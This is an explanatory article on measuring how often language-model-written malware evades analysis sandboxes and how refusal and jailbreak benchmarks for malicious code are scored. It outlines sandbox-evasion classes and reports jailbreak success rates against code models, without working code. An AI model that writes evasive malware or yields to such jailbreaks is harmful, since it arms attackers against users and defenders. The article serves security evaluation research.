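# Malware written by language models and automated sandboxes: how evasion is measured and what the rates show

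## Malware sandboxes, evasion and code-writing models

A malware sandbox is an isolated computer in which an analyst or an automated service runs a suspicious file and watches what it does. The computer is usually a virtual machine, which exists only as software on another machine, so the operator can delete it after each test and start a fresh copy. Security companies depend on sandboxes because they receive far more new files than people could examine by hand. Some malware (software written to do harm) appears harmless inside a sandbox and does its damage only on a victim's computer. Researchers have been measuring this behavior, called sandbox evasion, since at least 2008. A newer question is whether someone can get a language model, which produces text and program code on request, to write malware of this kind, and how often the result would escape analysis.

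Here "sandbox" always means the tool for analysing malware. In writing about AI, the word often means a closed environment that keeps an AI agent away from systems it should not touch.

### From file to verdict

Security products usually check a suspicious file first with the tests that need the least computing power. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs a typical sequence from vendors' public documentation. The product compares the file with blocklists of known malware and with signatures, which are patterns taken from earlier malware. If neither gives a clear answer, a machine-learning model estimates from the file's contents whether it is harmful. These steps are all static analysis, which judges a program by its contents without running it. Static analysis is fast and safe, and it is enough for most files.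 But malware authors can disguise a program's contents without changing what the program does, so the remaining files need dynamic analysis, which judges a program by what it does when it runs.

A sandbox copies a file onto a clean virtual machine and runs it for a fixed time. Monitoring tools inside or outside the virtual machine record the files the program creates, the other programs it starts, the settings it changes and the servers it contacts. Written rules or a trained model then turn this log into a score, and a file whose score passes a set threshold counts as malware. A higher threshold reduces false alarms on harmless programs but lets more malware through.

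The length of the run is also a compromise. Every extra minute reduces the number of files a sandbox can process in a day, but a very short run may end before the program has done anything harmful. In *SoK*, Alrawi, Yong Wong and colleagues reviewed 84 papers that used malware sandboxes and found that several detection teams had picked a time between two and six minutes without giving a reason. In *Does every second count?*, Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues (2021) found that most of their samples ran for either less than two minutes or more than ten, but 98% of the basic blocks (short stretches of code) that ran at all did so in the first two minutes. This is a good argument for short runs on ordinary malware, but it is less reassuring about evasion, because the count excludes code that a program held back throughout the run.

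### Scanners, sandboxes and endpoint software

Antivirus scanners, sandboxes and endpoint software all detect malware, and some studies treat a miss by one as a miss by all. Antivirus scanners rely heavily on static analysis, though many products now do more. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software watches programs on computers in everyday use and can stop them. A sandbox run of a minute or more is too slow when somebody is opening an attachment, so EDR has to judge the program by what it does on that person's machine. VirusTotal, a service that many researchers use, checks a file with dozens of antivirus engines and also runs some sandboxes, so a clean result there can mean several things.

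Kaya and colleagues tested how well malware detectors trained on sandbox logs work on logs from real computers. With false alarms on 1% of harmless programs, the detectors caught about 95% of malware in other sandbox logs but about 17% in logs from real computers. Detectors trained on logs from real computers caught about 49% there. Part of the gap arises because static analysis has already removed the easy cases by the time endpoint software has to judge a program's behaviour. Adjusting for that alone brought the 95% down to roughly 60%. Programs also behave differently from one machine to another, and the quirks a detector has learned from a particular sandbox are absent elsewhere. The logs from real computers were about six years old and came from customers of a single vendor, so the exact percentages may not hold for current products. Still, a detection or a miss in a sandbox is a poor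 guide to what would happen on an endpoint.

Each tool also catches some of the malware that the others miss. In an example from the same paper, static analysis catches 95% of malware and dynamic analysis catches 80% of the rest, so the combined product catches 99%. Malware that stays inactive in the sandbox must also eventually act on the victim's computer, where EDR is running, to be of any use to the attacker.

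### How a program withholds its behaviour

MITRE ATT&CK's *Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, divides sandbox evasion into three classes. System checks look for signs of a virtual or emulated machine, and user-activity checks look for signs that a person is using the computer. Time-based evasion delays the malware's activity or measures how time passes.

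The way companies run sandboxes makes all of these possible. An operator with thousands of files to test gives each virtual machine modest resources, starts it from a clean copy and stops it after a few minutes. A computer that somebody has owned for two years is full of documents and browsing history, and usually has somebody using it. A program that can detect these differences can stay inactive in the sandbox and act only on the real computer. A program may also avoid detection by waiting until the run ends, without checking where it is. Operators respond by making the virtual machine look used, imitating a user or speeding up its clock, and how well they do this has a large effect on what a sandbox records.

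Evasion is hard to measure because a program may be inactive in a sandbox for other reasons. The attacker's server may have shut down, or the program may need a component that the test machine lacks. Alrawi and colleagues cite a study of 1.6 million samples in which as many as 62% showed no activity in the sandbox. That percentage includes both evasion and ordinary failure, and nobody can separate the two using the sandbox log alone. Careful experimenters therefore also run the same sample on an ordinary machine, as a control, to show that it works at all.

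The detectors that Kaya and colleagues trained on sandbox logs learned to treat very short logs as a sign of malware. In one sandbox, a detector caught 89.8% of samples from malware families that seemed to be evading the sandbox, against 83.0% of samples from other families. The grouping was rough (nine families against 21, sorted by log length), but the result suggests that a program can hide its payload, the part that carries out its purpose, and still be flagged. Bypass rates for the same set of files could therefore differ depending on whether an experimenter counts hidden payloads or clean verdicts.

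### How common evasion was before language models

Published estimates of how much malware evades analysis range from almost none to most. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (Maffia, Nisi and colleagues, 2021) collects the earlier ones. Chen and colleagues reported in 2008 that 40% of 6,900 samples showed less malicious behaviour under observation, though only 4% did so because of a virtual machine. A year later, Bayer and colleagues found techniques aimed at their own sandbox in just 0.03% of 901,294 samples. In 2012, Branco and colleagues found techniques aimed at virtual machines in 81.4% of a much smaller set. The estimates differ partly because the teams counted different things. Maffia and colleagues also blame small datasets and methods that the earlier papers often left unclear.

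*A Systematical and longitudinal study of evasive behaviors in windows malware* (Galloro, Polino and colleagues, 2022) covers the longest period of the studies discussed here. The researchers catalogued 92 evasive techniques and analysed 45,375 Windows malware samples from 2010 to 2019. The prevalence of evasive samples rose by 12% over the decade, which the researchers call a slight increase, but the techniques in use changed significantly.

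Later papers credit this study with more striking figures, which should be treated with caution. Kaya and colleagues cite it for the claim that 40–80% of malware evades sandboxes. *Poster*, a short conference paper by Nguyen, Matsuzawa and colleagues on model-written evasion, cites it for two separate claims, that nearly 80% of samples show at least one evasive behaviour and that 40% of analyses end prematurely. The study's abstract contains neither figure, and the two citing papers cannot both be right about what the 40% measures.

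Maffia and colleagues ran 183,340 Windows programs through a tool that recognises 53 evasion techniques. The tool feeds false information to any check that would otherwise expose it, so the program keeps running and reveals its other techniques. Their percentages cover only the programs that started, which were about 85% of the malware and half of the harmless software.

| Programs that started | Share using at least one evasive technique |
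|---|---|
| Malware from 2016 | 32.0% |
| Malware from 2017 | 32.0% |
| Malware from 2018 | 29.8% |
| Malware from 2019 | 35.8% |
| Malware from 2020 | 40.4% |
| Harmless programs | 8.4% |

This count is broader than sandbox evasion because it includes anti-debugging, meaning checks for the tools a human analyst uses to step through a program. The researchers report anti-debugging in about 80% of recent samples and checks for a virtual machine in about 20%. Those shares must refer to evasive samples only, since just 40.4% of the 2020 malware used any evasion technique. On that reading, roughly 8% of the 2020 malware checked for a virtual machine, and timing and other methods would add to the total for sandbox evasion. Checks for virtual machines also became less common over the five years. The researchers suspect this is because so many companies now run their own servers on virtual machines,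 so malware that avoids them would miss real victims.

The count also depends on what qualifies as an evasive technique. Four operations often listed as evasive are also common in ordinary programming. The researchers ran samples with and without the tool's countermeasures, and in about 92% of cases a sample that used one of the four behaved the same either way, so they dropped all four. The most frequent one appeared in more than 55% of the samples in every dataset, so including it would have raised the 2020 rate from 40% to above 55%.

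Attackers still use sandbox evasion. Infosecurity Magazine, in *"Digital Parasite" Warning as Attackers Favor Stealth for Extortion*, relays a report in which the security company Picus ranked it fourth among the attack techniques it had observed. This rank does not measure prevalence, so it cannot extend the series above. The academic figures describe malware from before language models were widely used for programming. Apart from a few samples from January 2021, all of it dates from 2020 or earlier. Attackers were already writing evasive programs without models, so the existence of model-written ones would not by itself show uplift, meaning something an attacker can do only with a model.

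### Models that write code

A code-writing model is a language model trained on large amounts of program code as well as ordinary text. The user describes a task in plain words and the model returns a program, which the user can run, correct, or send back with a description of what went wrong. Some real malware contains such code. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers more than 400 samples with some AI element, which in some cases was code from a language model.

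Developers train most public models to refuse harmful requests, including requests for malware. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and a jailbreak is a way of asking that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. The refusal rate depends heavily on which requests the experimenter counts as harmful. Requests for evasive programs are hard to classify because defenders want such programs too. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, had a model write some with harmless payloads to find and repair a sandbox's weaknesses. The model's cooperation there is hard to call a failure, unlike cooperation with a request for working ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A refusal rate that mixes the two kinds of request is difficult to interpret.

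A model that agrees to help may still write code that does not compile, or that runs but does nothing useful. Nguyen and colleagues therefore discarded code that did not compile and ran every remaining program both on user machines and in sandboxes. They counted a success only when the payload ran on a user machine and stayed inactive in a sandbox. The run on a user machine was needed to distinguish evasive programs from broken ones, which would also stay inactive in a sandbox.

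The evidence on model-written malware therefore addresses three separate questions, and an experiment that answers one of them may leave the others open:

- Will the model write the code?
- Does the code work?
- Does it escape analysis?

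## How a bypass rate is calculated

Researchers calculate a bypass rate by dividing the number of programs that evaded the sandbox by the number of attempts that reached a chosen earlier stage. A request to a language model can fail at several stages before the resulting program is tested, so the choice of stage can change the rate severalfold.

### The chain of counts

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers send a model 200 requests for an evasive program with a harmless payload and count how many pass each step.

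| Step | Count | Share of previous step | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 200 | – | 100% |
| Answers with code | 120 | 60% | 60% |
| Programs that compile | 80 | 67% | 40% |
| Programs that work on an ordinary machine | 50 | 62.5% | 25% |
| Working programs that stay inactive in the sandbox | 20 | 40% | 10% |

The 20 evasive programs are 10% of requests, 25% of compiled programs and 40% of working programs. All three are correct bypass rates, but they have different uses. The 10% reflects the model's refusals and coding errors as well as the sandbox's weaknesses, so it is useful for estimating how many requests a person would need to get one usable program (here, ten). The 40% describes the sandbox better because it excludes programs that don't work and so pose no threat. The 25% is harder to interpret because it reflects coding errors but not refusals.

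Success rates in papers on jailbreaks have the same problem. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing two such rates is meaningful only if both accurately measure the same quantity. It finds that papers often define the rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. A paper on evasion can avoid this by reporting all five counts, so readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

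The 40% rate covers only the programs that worked. These may be simpler than the broken ones, which could make them easier or harder to catch. If somebody repaired the 30 broken programs, the rate among all 80 could be anywhere from 25% (if the sandbox caught every repaired program) to 62.5% (if it missed them all). The rate for working programs therefore does not predict how often malware would evade the sandbox if a more capable model wrote it or a person fixed the code.

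### Control runs

The researchers ran all 80 programs on an ordinary machine and found that 50 of them work. Without this control run, they could not tell the 30 broken programs from the 20 evasive ones, because both kinds do nothing in the sandbox, and they would report a bypass rate of 50 out of 80, or 62.5%.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a general formula for this kind of error. Suppose a test recognises a share *T* of the real successes and wrongly accepts a share *F* of everything else. A true rate *r* will then appear, on average, as

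*T* × *r* + *F* × (1 − *r*).

In the example, the true rate among compiled programs is 25%. All 20 real successes are inactive in the sandbox, so *T* is 100%. Of the other 60 programs, 30 are also inactive, so *F* is 50%. The formula gives 25% + 37.5%, the same 62.5%.

The error also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose a second model produces 80 programs that compile, of which only 30 work and 12 evade the sandbox. Its rate is again 40% of working programs. Without a control run, the researchers would count all 62 inactive programs as evasions, including the 50 that don't work, and report a rate of 77.5% of the 80. The model that writes worse code would then appear better at evasion.

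Ordinary failure is common enough in real malware to make this a serious problem. In *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments* (2012), Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues ran 10,670 samples for at least 15 minutes each. Only 39.7% showed any network activity, and some of those were only trying to reach servers that no longer answered. Alrawi and colleagues found that 72% of their samples from one malware family crashed in a sandbox they had configured with care, because of missing system components and incompatibility with Windows 10.

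A program can pass its control run and still fail in the sandbox for a reason unrelated to evasion, such as a missing component. Researchers can check for this by running a second version of each program, without the evasive part, in the same sandbox. If the payload runs in the plain version but not in the evasive one, the evasive part is the likely cause. Programs can also fail by chance. If 20 of 50 programs are evasive and working programs fail by chance in 10% of runs, about three of the other 30 will look evasive in a single run, which raises the measured rate from 40% to 46%. Repeating the runs reduces this error, because very few programs would fail by chance three times in a row.

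The sandbox also needs to be checked. Alrawi and colleagues recommend running malware with known behaviour and checking that the log records it correctly. They also ran a harmless program through both of their sandboxes to make sure that the patterns they used to recognise malware did not match it.

### What counts as escaping

So far, a program has counted as escaped if its payload stayed inactive. Researchers can also count a program as escaped if it scores below the sandbox's malware threshold, or only if the sandbox labels it "clean".

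In the invented example, suppose the sandbox logs no payload activity for 20 programs but still gives eight of them a high score. This is plausible because Kaya and colleagues found that a detector can learn to treat a very short log as suspicious. Suppose also that the sandbox logs the payload of three other programs but gives them a low score. In total, 15 programs (12 + 3) then score below the threshold. Some sandboxes have a middle label such as "suspicious". If six of the 15 receive it, only nine are "clean".

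| Test of success | Programs that pass | Share of 50 working programs |
|---|---|---|
| No payload activity in the log | 20 | 40% |
| Score below the malware threshold | 15 | 30% |
| Labelled "clean" | 9 | 18% |

The log is the best evidence of sandbox evasion itself, while the label is closer to what a customer of the security company would see. Researchers should count runs that end in an error or without a verdict as neither detections nor bypasses, and report the number of such runs.

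A harmless payload makes the label harder to interpret. If a program only writes a short text file, a sandbox that records this and labels the program "clean" is correct. Researchers who rely on labels or scores must therefore first show that the sandbox flags the same payload in a program without evasion.

Tests that depend on the absence of something are especially easy to pass by accident. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored one jailbreak in two ways, using 50 requests to each of three models. The jailbreak succeeded in 96.0% of the 150 cases when an answer only had to contain no phrase typical of a refusal, but in 2.7% when a second language model had to judge the answer specific and convincing. For one of the three models, the researchers read the 50 final answers and found that 31 merely restated the request. A sandbox log that records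 nothing suspicious is similar to an answer without a refusal, since neither shows that anything useful happened.

### One sandbox or several

Many experimenters submit each program to several sandboxes, and must decide whether to count it as escaping when any sandbox misses it or only when all of them do. Suppose five sandboxes each miss 20% of programs, independently of the others. Then at least one sandbox misses 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, of programs, a majority of the sandboxes miss about 6%, and all five miss 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Experimenters could therefore use the same results to report that most programs escape or that almost none do.

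The "any" rate also depends on the number of sandboxes. With ten, it rises to 89% even though no sandbox has become worse at detecting malware, so "any" rates are not comparable between a study with ten sandboxes and one with three.

Real sandboxes are unlikely to be independent, because many use similar virtual machines and run files for similar lengths of time. If all five missed exactly the same programs, the "any" and "all" rates would both be 20%. A small gap between the two rates therefore suggests that the sandboxes share a weakness. Reporting only one rate hides the gap, but a table with one row for each program and one column for each sandbox would show it.

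The most relevant rate depends on the circumstances of the attack. A company usually relies on one or two products, so an attacker with a particular target needs to get past only those, and the separate rate for each sandbox is the best guide. The "any" rate applies when an attacker can look for the victim with the weakest sandbox. The "all" rate applies when security companies share what they find, so that one detection soon protects everybody.

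### The margin of error

With only 50 working programs, chance has a large effect on the result. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. If the experiment were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The textbook formula is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of programs. For 20 out of 50, it gives a range of 26% to 54%.

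This method breaks down in small samples, most obviously when every program gives the same result. If the sandbox caught all 50 programs, the formula would give a range from 0% to 0%, as though 50 tests had proved that evasion was impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this by working backwards. It includes every true rate that would make the observed count unsurprising, and it calculates the spread from that true rate instead of from the observed one. With *z* = 1.96, the limits are

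(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 20 out of 50, this gives about 28% to 54%, close to the textbook result. For 0 out of 50, it gives 0% to about 7%, which is much more sensible than a range of zero width.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested these methods on simulated results with known true rates. Even with 100 results, the textbook method's 95% intervals included the true rate only 92.5% of the time. In small samples, the Wilson interval included the true rate about as often as intended, and so did a Bayesian method that starts by assuming all rates are equally likely and updates that assumption with the data. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against using the bootstrap, a common method that estimates the spread by repeatedly resampling the data, for samples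 under 100. Arawjo's own software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 results. Arawjo also cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

A confidence interval accounts only for chance. In the version of the experiment without a control run, the Wilson interval for 50 out of 80 is about 52% to 72%, which excludes both the 25% and the 40% that the researchers would have found with a control run.

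### Variants of one idea

The Wilson interval also assumes that each program is an independent test, but model-written programs often are not. A model can easily produce ten versions of a program, and all ten may recognise a sandbox in the same way. If that method fails for one version, it will probably fail for the others.

Suppose the 50 working programs are ten variants of each of five ideas, and that all variants of an idea succeed or fail together. The 20 successes then come from two of the five ideas. The rate is still 40%, but the Wilson interval for 2 out of 5 is about 12% to 77%. The other 45 programs add almost no information about how often such ideas succeed.

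Variants are usually similar but not identical, so the right interval lies between these extremes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, and clustering makes it larger when results within a group tend to agree. In the example with five ideas, it rises from about 7 to about 22 percentage points. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found the clustered error was about three times the ordinary one. Miller also suggests reporting the number of groups alongside the number of questions, which for evasion would mean the number of ideas alongside the number of programs.

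The correction can itself be unreliable when the sample is small. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model designed for groups was reliable for small samples of grouped questions, while the clustered formula and the Wilson interval were not. An experimenter with five ideas would gain more from collecting additional ideas than from using any formula.

Variants can change the rate as well as its margin. If one successful idea has 30 variants and four failed ideas have five each, 60% of the programs bypass the sandbox but only 20% of the ideas do. Collections of real malware have the same imbalance because some malware families change their files constantly, which produces many distinct samples. In a set that Rossow and colleagues examined, almost 80% of samples belonged to 10% of the families, according to one antivirus company's labels. They advise researchers to balance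 their samples across families or discuss how the imbalance affects the result.

### Repeated attempts

A researcher can raise almost any success rate by trying more often. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues point out that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. They also sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2, an older model from Meta. By their stricter test, no request succeeded when tried once, but half succeeded at least once in 100 attempts.

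Unequal numbers of attempts can invalidate a comparison of bypass rates. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that reported an 89% success rate for one jailbreak and 31% for another. The first rate was based on the best of 392 answers, and the second on a single answer. If each answer had a 1% chance of success, a jailbreak given 392 answers would reach a 98% success rate.

If the researchers in the invented experiment had allowed ten attempts at each request, the 20 successes would come from as many as 2,000 answers, so the 10% rate per request could be as low as 1% per answer. Attempts can also accumulate when somebody runs a program in the sandbox, shows the model the result and asks for a revision. This simulates an attacker who can test against the defender's own sandbox, so the resulting rate does not apply to an attacker who gets only one chance. Researchers should report the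 number of attempts at each step, the rule for stopping, and any repairs a person made to the code.

### Comparison sets and harmless programs

To measure uplift, researchers need a comparison set of human-written programs with the same payload, run in the same sandboxes at about the same time.

Small experiments can detect only large differences between the two sets. Suppose 20 of 50 model-written programs escape, against 15 of 50 written by people. The model-written programs' escape rate is 10 percentage points higher, but a version of the Wilson method for differences gives an interval from about 9 points lower to about 28 points higher. The experiment therefore does not show which set escapes more often. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, the researchers would need about 350 working programs in each set. At the invented experiment's rate of one working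 program for every four requests, the model-written set would require about 1,400 requests.

Researchers can get more from a small sample by running an evasive and a plain version of each program and comparing the results in pairs. Whatever makes a particular payload easy or hard to detect then largely cancels out. Miller recommends the same approach for comparing two models on the same questions.

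The test also needs harmless programs, because a sandbox that flagged every file would have a bypass rate of zero and be useless. Researchers therefore have to report how many harmless programs the sandbox flags at the same threshold, as Kaya and colleagues did. Some of those programs should use evasive techniques, since harmless software sometimes does.

The opposite mistake is to leave harmless programs in a malware collection. Rossow and colleagues estimated that 3% to 33% of the files submitted to a public analysis service were legitimate software. The upper figure is the share that no antivirus engine flagged, so it may include malware that the engines missed. If a third of a malware collection were harmless, a sandbox that classified every file correctly would appear to miss a third of the malware.

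### What researchers should record

Rossow and colleagues wrote their guidance after reviewing 36 papers from 2006 to 2011 that relied on running malware. Only one paper met all of the most important guidelines that applied to it, and papers at leading conferences did about as well as the rest. About a third did not name the operating system, and about a third did not state how long the malware ran. Missed malware was relevant to 21 of the papers, and fewer than half of those explained the misses. The typical paper tested only eight malware families. *Threats to Validity and Relevance in Security Research*, a later list by the research group VUSec that builds on this guidance, acknowledges that the group's own work contained several of the mistakes it lists.

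When a language model writes the malware, a study has more details to record, such as the model's version and the wording of the request. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security, and found at least one of nine common flaws in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7% of these flaws. One flaw is using a product name such as "ChatGPT", which can refer to several versions of a model, without a version number or date. Another is assuming that a result for one model holds for others. Small changes in the wording of a request can also produce very different answers, so a count based on one wording may not hold for another. In the paper's own experiments, resistance to jailbreaks varied between versions of the same model, which affects the first step of the chain, from requests to answers, before a sandbox is involved.

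## Tests of whether models refuse to write malware

A model has to agree to write a program before anyone can test that program in a sandbox. Researchers study this first step with refusal tests, in which they send a set of requests to several models and a judge labels each answer as a refusal or not. The judge is usually another language model, because a large test produces thousands of answers.

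Refusal tests resemble tests of secure programming but measure something different. In tests of secure programming, researchers ask a model for ordinary software and look for exploitable mistakes in the code. A model could refuse every request for malware and still write insecure software.

### The requests

*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen public sets of requests for malicious code, released between 2023 and 2025. The sets contain 100 to 12,662 requests each, but the larger sets are less varied than their size suggests. Language models produced the largest set by expanding 657 terms into requests. Another set has 3,520 requests because its makers combined each of 320 requests with eleven jailbreaks. The number of separate ideas in a set matters more than the total number of requests, as it does with variants of one evasive program.

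The sets also differ in the form of their prompts, which are mainly direct requests, requests with a claimed professional purpose, requests in disguised wording, and tasks divided over several turns of a conversation. Ten of the thirteen sets use only single requests, and just one, MOCHA, includes tasks divided over several turns. In that test, one model's refusal rate was 54 percentage points lower over several turns than for single requests.

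The test sets also categorize malware in incompatible ways. Some have no formal categories and one has 29, so Young and Moody drew up their own list of 22 to compare coverage. The sets rarely cover sandbox evasion separately. CyberSecEval, a series of tests from Meta, has 100 requests under "evasion", but that category covers avoiding detection in general. A model's refusal rate for malware as a whole is therefore a poor guide to how it would respond to a request for an evasive program with a harmless payload.

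Reported refusal rates vary greatly because the requests are so different. Models refused nearly all the direct requests in AdvBench, a widely reused set of 520 harmful requests from 2023. GPT-4.1 refused 0.5% of requests in CIRCLE, which asks models to run programs that use up a computer's memory, processor time or disk space. Young and Moody did not average the rates across sets because an average would have no clear meaning.

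A refusal test also needs harmless requests, for the same reason a sandbox test needs harmless programs. CyberSecEval 2 therefore measures how often models refuse harmless security requests that resemble malicious ones.

### Requests for code and requests for knowledge

Many test sets mix requests for a working program with requests for an explanation of how an attack works. The answers carry different risks, because someone who receives an explanation still has to write the program. Models also seem to treat the requests differently. Young and Moody report that in their own unpublished test, thirteen coding models refused nearly all requests for harmful knowledge but fewer of the matching requests for code. The gap between the two refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models.

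The mix of requests in a test set can therefore change a model's refusal rate a great deal. If a model refused 95% of requests for knowledge and 50% of requests for code, it would refuse 50% of a set that asks only for code, but about 84% of a set like AdvBench, where a quarter of the requests are for code.

For *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, Young and Moody (2026) had five language models label 3,133 requests from four existing sets as requests for either working code or knowledge. A label needed three votes. After further cleaning, the researchers kept 1,554 requests for code and, as a comparison, 388 for knowledge. *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) describes a later expansion to 4,748 requests for code and 1,923 for knowledge, using eight sets and a new panel of judges. Neither paper tests whether models refuse the requests.

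### Agreement between judges

If judges often disagree about a label, a rate based on one judge's labels is unreliable. Fleiss' kappa is a common measure of agreement among several judges. It compares how often they agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the share of pairs of judges that agree, averaged over all items. *P*ₑ is the share that would agree if the judges assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" and higher values as "almost perfect".

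Kappa can be misleading when nearly every item has the same label. The expanded collection includes 160 requests from a set called RedCode. All five judges labelled 100 of these as requests for code, and four of the five did so for the other 60. In a four-to-one split, six of the ten possible pairs of judges agree, so

*P*ₒ = (100 × 1 + 60 × 0.6) / 160 = 85%.

The judges chose "code" for 92.5% of the labels, so two labels picked at random would match 86.1% of the time (0.925² + 0.075²). The judges agreed slightly less often than that, which gives a kappa of −0.08, as if they had been guessing, even though the majority chose "code" for every request. On another set, CySecBench, they agreed about as often (84%), but kappa was 0.66 because the labels were more evenly divided. Young and Moody therefore report raw agreement alongside kappa. Refusal tests need to report both too, since some models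 refuse almost everything or almost nothing.

Kappa was 0.876 for the first collection, on the 2,488 requests that all five judges labeled, and 0.767 for the expanded one. These values measure how far the judges agree on what a request asks for, which is easier to judge than whether a long answer amounts to a refusal. The judges could also agree and be wrong, and neither paper compares the judges' labels with human labels.

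The new panel gave 94% of the original 3,133 requests the same label as the old panel had. Young and Moody treat this as strong evidence that the distinction between code and knowledge is real, because they say the panels had no judge in common. But by their own lists, Qwen3-Coder-Next was on both panels, and another judge was a newer version of an earlier one. The labels still look stable, but the test was less independent than the researchers claim. The two papers also differ on the old panel's results, with one reporting a majority for every request and the other counting 98 requests without one.

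Models used as judges can also refuse requests. The provider of one model on the new panel blocked 123 requests, 115 of them from AdvBench, so 22% of that judge's AdvBench labels are missing. A safety filter can remove the most obviously harmful items from a measurement.

None of the thirteen sets in the review came with a Fleiss' kappa for its refusal labels. RMCBench and MalwareBench both checked a sample of their judges' labels by hand, so Young and Moody go too far when they also criticise the sets for lacking human labels to check a model's judgement against.

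### RMCBench

*RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024) used 473 requests to test eleven models released between 2022 and 2024. Some requests described a program in words, and others gave the model malicious code to complete or translate into another programming language.

| Type of request | Requests | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 80 | 60.80% |
| Disguised wording | 102 | 28.43% |
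| Disguised wording plus a jailbreak | 100 | 36.18% |
| Completing existing code | 100 | 15.36% |
| Translating existing code | 91 | 7.29% |
| All | 473 | 28.71% |

The overall rate of 28.71% depends heavily on the mix of request types. With direct requests alone, it would have been more than twice as high.

Adding a jailbreak to disguised requests made models refuse them more often. Most of the jailbreaks had been circulating on a public website and targeted ChatGPT-3.5. That model's refusal rate fell from 22.55% to 4.00%, but six of the other ten models refused more often. A jailbreak that works on one model may therefore make another more likely to refuse, and results for one pairing of jailbreak and model do not generalize to others.

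GPT-4 labelled all 5,203 answers, including its own, as refusals, malicious or unclear, where "unclear" covered broken and irrelevant answers. Two of the researchers then checked 269 answers by hand. GPT-4 had correctly labelled all 60 refusals and mislabelled five other answers as refusals, so the refusal rates are fairly reliable. But it had also labelled 27 of the 38 broken or irrelevant answers as malicious. These 27 made up 14% of the answers in the sample that it labelled malicious.

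Chen and colleagues give the overall accuracy of the judge, GPT-4, as 96.2%, but in their table it matched the human label in 237 of 269 cases, or 88%. The higher figure seems to come from weighting the accuracy for each label by how often GPT-4 used it. This gives little weight to "unclear", the label GPT-4 rarely used and was least accurate on.

### MalwareBench

In *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) wrote 320 requests for malware and applied eleven jailbreaks to each, producing 3,520 prompts. They tested 29 models on this collection, called MalwareBench. According to the abstract, the average refusal rate was 60.93% for direct requests and 39.92% for jailbroken ones.

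The paper's tables show a smaller fall in the refusal rate. The average is 61.12% for direct requests and 49.65% for jailbroken ones, but the first average covers only 12 of the 29 models. Those 12 models refused 53.5% of the jailbroken requests, so among the same models the jailbreaks lowered the refusal rate by about 8 percentage points instead of 21.

Even this estimate depends on which language model judges the answers. When Li and colleagues had three models label the same answers to the jailbroken requests, the results differed by more than 20 points. The researchers also had three experts label 300 answers, and counted a judge's label as a mistake when it differed from the experts' majority label.

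| Judge | Refusal rate, 29 models | Refusal rate, 12 models | Answers mislabelled as refusals | Refusals mislabelled as answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.05% | 48.8% | 7.33% | 3.00% |
| GPT-4o mini | 63.20% | 64.4% | 24.67% | 1.33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.68% | 47.3% | 3.00% | 10.00% |

The error columns give shares of the 300 answers. GPT-4o mini wrongly labelled about a quarter of these answers as refusals, which explains most of the difference. If the 300 answers were typical, correcting for the errors would change the three rates for all 29 models to about 41%, 40% and 48%.

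The 12 models refused 61.1% of the direct requests, but the paper does not identify the judge that labelled those answers. The jailbreaks lowered the refusal rate by 14 percentage points when Llama 3.3 labelled the answers, but raised it by 3 points when GPT-4o mini did. Two of the models, o1-preview and Llama 3.3 itself, refused jailbroken requests more often than direct ones with either judge.

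The refusal rate here also depends on the mix of requests. On average, the models refused 71% of jailbroken requests for denial-of-service attacks, which overload a server, but 38% of those for stealing information. One table gives the six categories of malware equal weight, which raises the average refusal rate from 49.65% to 56.25% for the same answers.

The newest model in RMCBench is from 2024, and the newest in MalwareBench, DeepSeek-R1, is from 2025. Resistance to jailbreaks can change between versions of the same model, so neither test can show how often the models of late 2026 refuse. Young and Moody's test of thirteen models may include newer ones, but their summary doesn't list the models or their individual refusal rates.

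### When success rates are comparable

Papers on jailbreaks usually report an attack success rate, the share of requests for which the jailbreak obtained an answer that the judge counted as harmful. Unequal numbers of attempts can distort a comparison of two models' rates, as the previous section described, and so can the judge, even if it is equally accurate for both models.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models whose true success rate is 50%. The judge labels 80% of each model's answers correctly, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. For the first model, the judge counts 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures as successes. For the second, it counts 76% of the successes and 16% of the failures. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the difference in the judge's errors.

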